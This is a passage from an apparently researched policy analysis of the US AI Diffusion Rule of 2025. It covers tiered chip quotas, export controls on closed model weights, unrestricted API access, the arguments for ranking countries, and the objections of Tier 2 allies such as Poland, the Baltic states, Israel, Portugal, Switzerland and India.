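An Indian data center company without vetted status could import about 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception. Beyond that, it would compete with every other unvetted Indian buyer for 50,000 H100s over three years. If BIS granted it national status, its limit in India would be 60,000 by the second quarter of 2025, more than the whole country's ordinary allocation through 2027. By 2027 it could hold 320,000, over six times that allocation. None of these chips would count against India's 50,000, and a second vetted company would have its own limit of 320,000.

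The Indian company could outgrow the American one in India. Its limit would pass the American company's 70,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2025 and reach 320,000 in 2027. The American company would need about 4.6 million H100s worldwide to be allowed that many in India.

A Tier 2 country therefore had no overall ceiling. Its total depended on how many of its companies passed the vetting and how many foreign cloud companies chose to build there. BIS wanted companies to qualify for vetted status and wrote that the allocations would encourage them to do so. The figure of 50,000 chips per country understates what a Tier 2 country could receive if its companies could pass the vetting, but is about right if they could not. This is why the inconsistency about government agreements matters. On the stricter reading, an Indian company could have met every security condition and still been left with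 the small quotas because the Indian government had not signed an agreement.

### Closed model weights

A quota works for chips because a hundred of them cannot do the work of 100,000. For model weights, BIS restricted who could hold them instead of setting a quota, because anyone with one copy can run the model and make more copies.

A new entry on the Commerce Department's export control list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used training operations as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier, including developing chemical and biological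 weapons.

In a technical note, the Bureau of Industry and Security showed how to count operations for a simple model:

training operations = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data used in training. Running one piece of data through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backward to adjust the weights takes another 4N. By this formula, a language model with a trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, or word fragments.

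Developers had to include fine-tuning in the count of training operations. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to add the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model was closed, the operations used to train it. Otherwise a company could have used a controlled model to train a smaller one and exported the smaller one freely.

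BIS exempted published weights, whatever the size of the model. It knew of no open model trained above the threshold, and it judged that for the time being the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. It gave the examples of small research groups studying AI safety and small companies building translation tools. A company could also take a published model, train it further and keep the result closed. The new model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of what it would take to match the best published model. (In the preamble, BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

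Another exemption let the threshold rise as developers published stronger open models. BIS did not control a closed model if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than were needed to match the best published model on a range of common benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a motive to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

Whether a company could hold the weights of the remaining models depended on where it was headquartered. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could use a license exception. Their sites in Tier 2 did not need VEU status but had to meet the VEU conditions on physical security, cybersecurity and staff. BIS applied a presumption of denial to companies headquartered in Tier 2, arguing that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model and that nobody could then stop copies from spreading.

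Even with National VEU status, an Indian company might own 320,000 H100s and still be unable to store a controlled American model in its own data center. Gibson Dunn's summary of the rule lists a presumption of denial for closed weights in both Tier 2 and Tier 3. A Tier 2 company therefore had far better access to chips than a Chinese one, but hardly better access to closed weights. The Tier 2 country kept one advantage, since an American company could run its models from a secure site there.

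BIS also claimed authority over models that foreign developers trained abroad. Its new foreign direct product rule covered closed weights above the threshold if the developer had produced them with chips or servers subject to US export controls. Nearly all advanced chips are subject to those controls, so a French laboratory that trained such a model in Paris would have needed an American license to send the weights to a company in Brazil, even if it had finished the training on other hardware. Gibson Dunn calls the scope "breathtaking" and doubts that all foreign developers would learn of the claim or comply with it.

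An American cloud company that hands finished weights to a foreign firm's subsidiary in Virginia has not exported anything yet, and BIS addressed this gap in its warning to cloud companies. It told them to ask customers from outside Tier 1 whether they meant to send the weights abroad and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer that one was needed. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), another law firm's guide, concludes that cloud companies had at least a duty to ask before handing over the weights.

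### Why access through an API stayed free

A company that could not hold a frontier model's weights could still use the model. Most businesses use these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed no new restrictions on APIs or applications such as chatbots for users in any tier.

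The main reason is that the customer receives only the model's output. The weights stay on a server that the developer or its cloud provider controls, so the customer cannot copy them. The developer's safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, also stay in place. BIS noted that people who hold the weights can remove such safeguards more easily. BIS hoped that controlling where the weights and the large clusters were would reduce the risk of theft while letting people everywhere benefit from the models.

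BIS also had a commercial reason. It wanted American developers to keep their lead, and it accepted that they might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. For vetted data centers, BIS said it would restrict API access, or the renting of chips to run models, only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing power in the United States.

A customer who sends enough requests to an API may be able to reconstruct part of the model from the answers. BIS therefore required vetted data centers to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to controlled weights. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the data center had to narrow that connection to a well-defined API and test it against such attacks. Vetted companies also had to make sure Chinese military and intelligence bodies did not use their chips.

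Unrestricted API access spared ordinary users in Tier 2 much of the practical harm from the control on model weights. A hospital in Warsaw or a bank in Mumbai could use the same models as one in Berlin. But as long as the best models were closed, a company from Tier 1 had to run them, and the customer's government could not change that by building a data center.

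## The case for ranking countries

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, and it ranked countries to decide whose companies could skip the license and whose faced a quota. Biden officials and outside supporters defended the rule with four main arguments, about smuggling, the location of the largest computing clusters, bargaining power and predictability. Some of these arguments support the license better than they support the ranking.

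### Controls on a few countries leak

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips at home can buy them through a subsidiary or a front company in a country where sellers need no license. If BIS extends its controls to that country, the company can try another. The argument for a worldwide license requirement assumes that such a company can move faster than BIS can write new rules, and that a front company's order often looks like an ordinary customer's.

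Experience with earlier export controls gave this some support. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a detailed defense of country tiers, notes that BIS extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023 partly because it feared diversion to China. Smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Carnegie expected new controls there to push smugglers to India, Latin America or other parts of Asia, and compared the effort to whack-a-mole.

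Chinese companies can use advanced chips without bringing them into China, because they can use data centers abroad remotely. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, made this point in *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a podcast recorded two days after the rule came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that requiring licenses worldwide would let it see where advanced chips were, who had them and what they were used for.

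Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also supported the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls a worldwide license "crucial" because Chinese firms kept setting up shell companies in third countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* concludes that the rule and a companion rule on checks by chip factories together closed most of the loopholes Chinese buyers had used.

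This is a good argument for a worldwide license requirement but a weaker one for ranking countries. A worldwide requirement would let BIS follow smugglers to any country. BIS gave up part of that ability by exempting eighteen partners, and one of Anthropic's examples of smuggling involved a company in South Korea, a Tier 1 country. The exemption makes sense only if officials cannot review every sale and have reason to expect fewer front companies in Tier 1.

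### Where the largest clusters should stand

A buyer with no link to China could still build a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the largest clusters in low-risk countries. In the BIS press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries.

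This argument assumes that the host country affects a cluster's safety even when the owner is American. According to the Carnegie Endowment, tight controls stem partly from fears that a foreign government could divert the technology to China, leave it open to spies or seize the data center. The argument also assumes that companies will not choose the safest sites on their own. CSIS criticized the rule but agreed on this point, observing that cloud companies go where power is cheap, building is easy and governments offer financial incentives.

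BIS also wanted to give developers and officials time to study the risks of each generation of models and prepare safeguards before those models were available everywhere. Letting the most advanced weights and the largest clusters spread in stages would provide that time. This helps explain why BIS kept the limits for vetted Tier 2 companies about a year behind the frontier.

According to Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*, Sullivan also wanted to keep AI infrastructure from moving offshore the way chip and battery production had, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back. Anthropic expanded on the comparison, noting that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and that Chinese firms had come to dominate solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which Americans had first commercialized.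 It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build data centers at home and abroad at once, so without controls the United States might depend on foreign ones within three to five years.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping more chips in the United States, since American developers were short of computing power. The industrial argument also does little to justify the tiers, because clusters in Norway and Poland are equally offshore. It better supports the requirement that American cloud companies with universal vetted status keep half their computing power at home.

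Placing clusters in trusted countries does more against seizure and the diversion of chips than against hackers who steal models. Heim pointed out that thieves usually steal digital goods by hacking, without entering the building, and that American providers were still vulnerable. BIS could not fix that vulnerability with an export rule, because moving a chip within the United States is not an export.

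### Scarce chips as leverage

US officials had already used access to chips to change a foreign company's behavior. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, needed US approval to receive Nvidia's chips. The Carnegie Endowment recounted that after months of negotiation, G42 divested from Chinese firms, removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and took Microsoft as a partner. In return, it got access to the chips.

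With the AI Diffusion Rule, officials turned this kind of bargain into a standing offer. Companies could get more chips by qualifying for vetted status, and governments could get more by giving assurances. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". Heim said buyers could not side with both the United States and China.

The offer works only if buyers value the chips more than their ties to China, and if nobody else can sell them comparable chips in large numbers. Officials believed China could not, because it was still struggling to meet its own demand. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepted that the rule would reduce trust in the United States but doubted that this would soon produce a rival supplier. She noted that governments had complained for eight or nine years about depending on China for critical minerals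 but had done little to replace it as a supplier.

Leverage also requires an attractive reward, and BIS offered governments only a larger quota, not promotion to Tier 1. Heim described a country's place under the published rule as "there you are and you're going to stay there". Bargaining power is therefore a reason for a ranking that lets countries move up, unlike the published one.

### Published limits instead of private deals

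The G42 negotiations frustrated nearly everyone involved, and the Carnegie Endowment judged such negotiations too cumbersome to repeat for each country. Heim said officials had agreed on the conditions of earlier licenses in private, so other companies could not know what was expected of them, and every shipment needed its own license. The rule made the quotas and security conditions public. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the country allocations for 2025 to 2027 in advance "to provide predictability".

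Egan called this openness a striking change. When the US government screens foreign investments for security risks, companies learn the decision but seldom see how officials reached it. The praise fits the quotas and data center conditions better than the ranking, because BIS never explained why it assigned any particular country to its tier.

A senior official also promised an end to "fairly long delays in licensing" even for small orders, according to Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025). That was an improvement for companies in the Gulf. Most other Tier 2 buyers had faced no such delays, and BIS was replacing their open access with a predictable limit.

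### Why defenders preferred a list of countries

Defenders of the ranking doubted that BIS had enough staff to require a license everywhere and judge each buyer on its merits instead. In CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, the transcript of an event held the day after the rule came out, BIS head Alan Estevez said the bureau's budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for one new office, while its licensing work had at least doubled and become more complex. Its computer system was so old that staff had to search by hand for past decisions about a blacklisted company.

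The licensing process is also slow. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments can each vote to refuse a large application or add conditions, and a disagreement can in theory reach the president. The Carnegie Endowment warned that putting thousands of applications through this process without a general policy was "a recipe for exporting nothing at all". A list of countries gave officials such a policy and let them concentrate on large orders from Tier 2.

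The quotas were also meant to make the rule easier to enforce. CSIS called them an admission of the limits of enforcement. With fewer spare chips in Tier 2, fewer could leak to China, and companies that wanted more would have to move into vetted data centers that officials could audit. But BIS could have created that incentive without ranking countries, by putting the same limit on every unvetted buyer in the world. The ranking mainly spared Tier 1 companies from having to qualify.

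The ranking would have meant less work for BIS than a worldwide license requirement without exceptions, but not less than the bureau had in 2024. BIS would have had to process large orders from countries it had never controlled before, applications for vetted status, and the reports that followed. Egan said the rule had expanded the bureau's responsibilities immensely and made no sense without new technology, better procedures or more money.

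Carnegie gave the clearest defense of the ranking itself, because it compared country tiers with a worldwide license requirement that had no tiers. The government could use such a requirement to keep nearly all advanced chips in the United States, or to make every country negotiate its own deal. Carnegie opposed keeping the chips at home because American companies needed the electricity available in allies such as Australia, Canada and Norway, and because Japan and the Netherlands might retaliate by relaxing their own controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China. It opposed separate deals because the State and Commerce Departments could not handle dozens of negotiations at once.

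Other supporters were less committed to the ranking. Heim called the rule one of several ways to deal with smuggling and remote access. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the whole rule, but its evidence on smuggling supports the license, and its evidence on offshoring supports limits on building abroad. CNAS (2025) recommended a fallback that needed no ranking. If the administration weakened other protections, it could still grant licenses on condition that data centers check the identity of customers using frontier-scale computing power.

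### What the arguments assumed about American chips

In April 2025, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, stated the premise behind all four arguments. He said the United States and its allies had such an advantage in designing, making and using computing power that they should be careful where they sent it (Combs, *'Nvidia has done just fine'*, 2025).

The arguments are much weaker without that lead. If Chinese factories could make equally good chips in quantity, Chinese companies would have little reason to smuggle American ones. Other countries could build the largest clusters with Chinese chips wherever they liked, and a company like G42 could refuse Washington's terms. The fixed quotas also depended on the lead, because BIS was committing to them through 2027 and would have had to revise them if a rival supplier appeared sooner. Heim sensibly wanted someone to check every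 six months or year whether the balance was still right, but companies cannot plan around quotas that change so often.

Anthropic expected the lead to grow. It argued that as American chips improved, countries confined to older ones might pay ten times as much to train a model by 2027. It also expected extremely powerful AI as early as late 2026, so it considered even a short delay for China valuable. Estevez expected less from export controls. He said they would slow China down but not stop it, and that American companies would still have to innovate faster.

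Buchanan also argued that the controls had cost American business little, since demand for AI chips was so high that Nvidia had "done just fine". This was fair evidence about the controls of 2022 and 2023, but not about what the new quotas would cost, because companies did not yet have to comply with them.

### Changes that supporters wanted

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo conceded on the day of the rule's release that "no rule is perfect", Export Compliance Daily reported. She hoped the next administration would make full use of the 120-day comment period. Several outside supporters thought the list of countries needed the most work.

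The Carnegie Endowment suggested adding Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the European Union to Tier 1. It thought that these countries posed little smuggling risk and were important markets for American cloud companies, and that excluding them would seriously harm diplomatic relations. It would have kept India in Tier 2 but with a larger quota, because India was likely to use up the standard one quickly. It also wanted to drop the 7 percent limit on vetted cloud companies in any one Tier 2 country, which it thought added little to the 25 percent limit and the security conditions.

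Carnegie, Heim and Anthropic all wanted countries to be able to move up, but they disagreed about how much to tell them. Heim wanted BIS to publish the conditions for joining Tier 1. Carnegie wanted it to say that promotion was possible without specifying the required reforms, so that American negotiators could ask for more. Anthropic proposed written agreements through which countries could qualify for more chips. Before a country with a high smuggling risk could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies, it would have to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

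Anthropic and Carnegie also thought the license-free allowance of 1,700 H100s a year was too generous. Anthropic valued an order of that size at about $40 million and worried that smugglers would place many such orders. BIS planned to count a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, but that works only if officials can find out who owns each shell company. Carnegie proposed a limit of about 300 that would double each year for three years as chips improved. It would have reached 2,400, more than the original allowance, so it would have been much stricter only at first. Anthropic proposed no figure and left the limit to the departments that vet buyers.

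Anthropic also asked for more money for enforcement. It urged the government to keep the rule in force while amending it, because any pause would give Chinese firms time to stockpile chips.

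## The objections of partners placed in Tier 2

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, objected to the ranking on 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, its commissioners for technology and trade, wrote that they were concerned about limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", and argued that letting it buy advanced chips "without limitations" would also serve American security and business.

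Over the next four months, other governments in Tier 2 protested in public or asked privately for better terms. They complained that Washington had ranked loyal military allies below other partners, split the EU's single market, refused to give its reasons, and put national computing projects in doubt.

### Who protested and who bargained

Polish ministers objected publicly on 15 January. *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), from the national news agency PAP, quoted Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, who called the decision "incomprehensible" and wanted the United States to treat all EU countries the same. He said Washington had not told Poland beforehand. A deputy foreign minister raised the matter with the US ambassador that day, and the foreign ministry said the United States had promised consultations. Poland later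 sent comments to the US government's review of the rule, according to Polish Radio (2025).

Estonia followed on 16 January. In The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'* (2025), Prime Minister Kristen Michal called the division of Europe neither reasonable nor acceptable, and Foreign Minister Margus Tsahkna wanted the "error" corrected as soon as possible. By the next day, the three Baltic foreign ministers had jointly objected to the exclusion of several countries from Tier 1. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and harm to the Baltic states' AI industries.

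Lithuania's economy minister, Lukas Savickas, responded more humbly. In LRT's *US excludes Lithuania from AI chip partners, imposes export controls* (2025), he wondered where his country had "made mistakes" and promised to ask the US ambassador. "If there is something we can fix, it has to be done," he said.

Other governments preferred to bargain. On 7 February, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, for a waiver. Lutnick made no promises, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025), and a senior Trump official said the administration could not "start making exceptions right now". Portugal's ministries did not comment, but ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal’s chip purchases* cited a source in April who said the government had already sent Washington its counter-arguments.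 Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reported the same month that Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs had hired the American law firm Akin Gump to win full access to AI chips.

India had more people and larger computing plans than the other partners that objected, but it complained least. Official sources said on 16 January that the government was evaluating the rule's impact, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). An unnamed official, quoted in Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India’s AI Mission?*, said the rule was "not an immediate crisis". India would raise the matter through iCET, a technology partnership with the United States that India's national security adviser led on the Indian side. By April, Indian participants in a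 discussion summarized by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) were seeking a joint statement in favor of open models, and many felt that export controls should not apply to published weights. BIS had already exempted published weights, so the participants were asking for protection against a later change.

The ten EU members in Tier 1 had little to gain from reopening the list. The other 17 got help mainly from EU institutions, which act for all 27 members. Members of the European Parliament raised the issue with the Commission in a debate on 11 February but planned no resolution. The Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) records their complaint that the rule jeopardized a common European approach to AI.

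Europe had one strong bargaining tool: American chip companies depend on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Netherlands, however, was in Tier 1. Holger Hoos, a German AI researcher interviewed in Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025), raised the idea of withholding the machines but warned that the attempt might destroy ASML.

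### Trusted with fighter jets, limited on chips

Poland and the Baltic states based much of their case on defense. Michal counted them among NATO's biggest contributors and pointed to the security information they exchange with the United States. Poland was also buying 32 F-35 fighters, and Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) treats the purchase as proof that Washington trusted the country with sensitive technology. The same article quotes President Andrzej Duda complaining that Poland had landed in the "second basket". Jarosław Królewski, the founder of a Polish AI company, called the ranking perhaps "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II".

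Defenders of the rule can answer that a country can be excellent at guarding fighter jets and still have too few customs officers to police the sale of AI chips. An air force keeps its F-35s on military bases, but private companies buy AI chips, and a front company can resell them before anyone visits its office.

There were signs of this risk in the Baltic region. According to *Latvia joins Baltic concerns over US decision to restrict AI chip exports* (The Baltic Times, 2025), Lithuanian experts suspected that the three Baltic countries were placed in Tier 2 because of the danger of sanctions evasion, since they had been mentioned in connection with goods passing to Russia and Central Asia. Rėdas Šimelis, of Lithuania's largest importer of Nvidia products, said in *Will Lithuania be affected by US chip export controls?* (Deveikis, 2025) that about once a week somebody asked him for 100 AI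 chips at 25,000 euros each. One such order would be worth 2.5 million euros, while his company's entire 2024 turnover was about 3 million. He said he was very cautious about these requests because he had promised Nvidia that he would check his buyers.

The country quota would have done little to stop such orders, so Šimelis's own caution was the better safeguard. An order of a hundred chips fell well within the small-order exception, and the supplier would not even have had to notify BIS in advance.

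The defenders' answer also addresses only diversion. Years of defense cooperation are good evidence of political alignment, the other criterion, and BIS never said which of the two Poland or Estonia had failed.

### A border inside the single market

Goods move between EU countries without customs checks, so a company in Munich can normally sell a server to one in Kraków as easily as to one in Berlin. The AI Diffusion Rule introduced US restrictions on trade between the two countries by placing Germany in Tier 1 and Poland in Tier 2. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the worldwide license requirement covered reexports as well as exports from the United States. EU free-movement law binds the EU's own members, so it does not stop the United States from attaching conditions to goods that remain under US export law after they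 reach Europe.

A chip in Germany could therefore legally move to Poland only with some form of US permission. A German company that had bought 5,000 H100s under the nearly unrestricted exception for Tier 1 would need a US license to sell them to a data center company in Warsaw, and the chips would use up a tenth of Poland's country allocation. If the Polish buyer had vetted status, the sale would not need a separate license. The German company could also move the chips to its own site in Warsaw if it had universal vetted status and stayed within the percentage limits.

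If the German company had simply trucked the servers to Poland, it would have broken US law, but no customs officer would have stopped the truck at the border. BIS would have had to rely on companies' records and its power to punish them later. Euronews (2025) asked where an importer would have to apply for a license if chips moved between EU countries, and noted that some members have national export controls that the EU does not always mirror.

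The rule's defenders argue that free movement is a reason to be careful with the EU. If chips can cross its internal borders unseen, the whole union is only as secure as its weakest customs service, and promising Tier 1 access to all 27 members would reward some that had not earned it. But the same reasoning counts against BIS's own list. A smuggler who could exploit weak enforcement in Poland could have chips delivered to Germany, in any quantity and without a license, and then move them to Poland. Officials who distrusted Polish enforcement therefore had reason to worry about every EU country with an open border to Poland. The split made more sense as a way to decide where companies built large clusters, because a building full of servers is hard to hide or move.

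Customers could still rent chips across the new boundary between tiers mostly without restriction, so the boundary mainly affected those who wanted to own large numbers of chips or hold controlled model weights.

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, asked Washington in May to put every EU member in Tier 1 under a single designation, which was close to what Gawkowski and the Commission wanted. A single designation would have ended the division between EU members, but also removed any pressure on individual members to improve their controls.

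### Reasons that nobody received

In its press release on the rule, BIS quoted an official who promised "greater clarity to our international partners", but it said little about how it had chosen the eighteen partners, and governments did not learn more by asking. Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official at the Commission, told members of the European Parliament on 19 February that the Americans had "simply not given us an explanation for their choice". Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy for responding to Donald Trump’s* reports that some members were annoyed with the Commission for knowing so little. The new administration was still deciding what it wanted from AI policy, which Rubinacci said was holding up the talks.

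People guessed at the reasons for the ranking. Swiss Economics Minister Guy Parmelin, quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*, asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow his country's development. The analyst Antonia Hmaidi told Euronews that the choice was "baffling", and thought Washington might have passed over countries that were less advanced in AI. ECO News attributed Portugal's placement to its closeness to China, whose state holds large stakes in Portugal's electricity companies, its largest listed bank and other strategic firms. But in 2023 Portugal had gone further than most EU members by in effect banning the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. A Portuguese official who believed that closeness to China explained the placement could not tell whether the ban had made any difference.

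Israelis had the most specific explanation for their country's placement in Tier 2. According to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*, they believed it was because Israel had not passed the rules against technology leakage to China that the United States had requested since 2021. An earlier government had signed a memorandum on the subject but fell before completing the agreement. By February 2025, finance ministry officials were holding talks on the arrangements they thought Washington wanted.

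This lends some support to the defenders' claim that a lower rank gives governments a reason to act. More support comes from the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), which in May described how EU members had worked together to add AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies to their export control lists, and linked the effort to the American plan to restrict Nvidia processors. It said the members wanted to promote trust between transatlantic partners. All 27 members, including those already in Tier 1, joined the political declaration. But European governments and their partners had been pressing for such additions since 2022, so the ranking was at most one reason among several. Baker McKenzie's *Swiss government announces amendment of dual-use goods control lists* (2025) reports that Switzerland also widened its controls on 1 May, as part of a general effort to match its main trading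 partners.

Defenders could cite the Carnegie Endowment's argument that silence gave American negotiators more leverage, but that tactic works only if negotiators tell each government privately what they want. Israel at least had an old American request to consult. Savickas had offered to fix any problem but needed someone to tell him what it was.

### Whether the quotas would have hurt by 2027

Officials and experts in several Tier 2 countries admitted that the quotas would not hurt them soon. Dariusz Standerski, Gawkowski's deputy, said Poland was using less than 10 percent of the new limit. *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (Notes from Poland, 2025) reports that he expected no halt to Polish AI that year or the next but called the limit a long-term problem. Wójtowicz and Zaręba estimated that Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips, mostly in universities and research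 centers, and also judged the short-term effects minor.

Figures from other countries support the same conclusion. The table compares them with the ordinary allocation of 50,000 H100s per country. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward that allocation, so the figures for existing machines give only an idea of demand.

| Country | Reported number of chips | Share of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
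| Poland | About 5,000 installed | 10 percent |
| Portugal | About 130 in its supercomputer Deucalion | Under 1 percent |
| Switzerland | 10,752 in its supercomputer Alps | 22 percent |
| India | About 10,000 that the government was buying | 20 percent |

In Lithuania, Šimelis's company could have bought about 120 AI chips with its entire 2024 turnover. Lithuania's allocation would have cost about 1.25 billion euros at the price he quoted.

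*U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential*, by the Swiss technology association CH++, made the strongest case that a European country would run short of chips. It divided the Swiss allocation into about 16,500 chips a year and calculated that the 20 largest Swiss companies would use 60 percent of that if each bought 500. The calculation left out the exception for small orders, which would have covered 500 chips for each company, or even three times as many. The Alps supercomputer was a better example, because replacing its chips one for one with Nvidia's newer B200s would have taken about half of the Swiss allocation. But an official at the national supercomputing center told Swissinfo that it had enough chips for now and might upgrade in, for example, 2028 to 2032, which would be after the published quotas ended.

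There was a similar worry about European supercomputers. Science|Business counted five of the EU's nine shared supercomputers in Tier 2 countries, with three more planned there. Greece and Luxembourg were also due to host two of the first "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to such machines. A Commission spokesman said only that the rule "may potentially" affect them. If the other machines were similar in size to Deucalion, new ones would have fit easily within the quotas.

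The chip limits were low compared with the commercial data centers planned in some Tier 2 countries. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the 50,000 chips allowed per country would fill a site of about 70 megawatts. The Indian conglomerate Reliance was planning a one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia in Jamnagar, which could hold some 700,000 H100s if Reliance filled it with AI chips. A site under construction at Sines in Portugal was to have 1.2 gigawatts. Even a vetted Tier 2 company could have had only 320,000 H100s in 2027, enough to fill about 450 megawatts. The Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) warned that a company using newer chips would reach that limit sooner.

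Portugal also hoped for one of the EU's "AI gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. In ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* (2025), a Commission source called chip supply a "relevant practical consideration" for such projects but encouraged every country to apply. Portugal's ordinary allocation could not have supplied a gigafactory even after doubling. A vetted owner might have had enough chips by 2027, when its limit would have covered about 140,000 B200s. BIS could fairly reply that it wanted projects of this size in vetted data centers. But on the stricter reading of the rule, a Portuguese owner could not qualify until its government reached an arrangement with Washington.

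The quotas were therefore unlikely to constrain governments and universities in these countries by 2027. But they could well have constrained companies that wanted to build sites as large as Jamnagar or Sines, depending on who passed the vetting and how fast the sites filled up.

Uncertainty did harm sooner. Standerski said that multi-year public purchases were hard to plan because the limits ran only to 2027 and a new administration might "arrange the world completely differently". Marcel Salathé, who helps run the AI center at a technical university in Lausanne, said planning was impossible without knowing whether orders would arrive. Tier 1 countries faced some of the same uncertainty, since a later president could move them to another tier, and Hoos thought Germany should worry. Israel's defense ministry sped up its chip purchases to get ahead of the restrictions, according to Ynet's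 *Left out of the future*.

### Chips or standing

Most of the early anger was about status. The protests began within days, well before any country could have run short of chips, and the ministers who complained talked mainly about loyalty and trust. Standerski conceded that Poland had enough chips on the same day that Gawkowski said Washington did not understand that it had "a loyal ally" in Poland. Axios judged that the rule's immediate effect on Israel was mostly reputational. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, who chaired the Israeli parliament's innovation committee, worried about what the United States was "signaling" about her country.

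Being left off the list of close allies seems to have angered partners more than losing chips did. India's companies planned far larger data centers than Estonia's or Lithuania's, yet India used private channels and avoided a quarrel. It has no defense treaty with the United States and may have expected less from Washington. Poland and the Baltic states had built their security on being close allies, and the White House had just published a list of "key allies and partners" without them. BIS could have avoided some of the insult by calling the eighteen countries on the list something else.

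The complaint was partly about wounded pride, but it also had a commercial side because investors read the list too. Rui Oliveira, who directs a Portuguese computing center, told ECO News that nobody in Portugal bought nearly enough chips to reach the limit. He worried about the map, which showed Portugal in a different color from all its neighbors, and expected it to have commercial effects. Globes argued more concretely that most Israeli companies could stay under the license-free limit, but American cloud companies would have less reason to build in Israel when they could expand more freely in Tier 1.

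The only case of lost investment that came close to showing this is weak evidence. In spring 2025 the Spanish property company Merlin cut 72 megawatts from a data center it was building near Lisbon and added 78 in Madrid. That was enough power for about 50,000 H100s, which happened to be Portugal's whole allocation. ECO News presented the move as an effect of the American restrictions, but in the quotes it published the chief executive gave no reason for the move, and a developer can have many reasons to prefer Madrid.

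When the Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule, the reactions were again largely about status. The Polish embassy in Washington thanked the administration and called Poland "a trusted ally", according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. Gawkowski told Polish Radio that his government had lobbied for the change for months. A Commission spokesperson quoted in Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* was pleased that Washington now recognized the damage done by "downgrading" dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, however, talked about trade and growth, Israel National News reported.

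## The objection that the ranking would weaken the United States

While governments in Tier 2 complained mainly about how the AI Diffusion Rule treated them, its American critics argued that it would hurt the United States. These critics agreed that China should not get advanced chips, but they expected the quotas to push other countries to buy from Chinese suppliers and to deprive American companies of the sales that paid for their lead.

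### How quotas could help Chinese chipmakers

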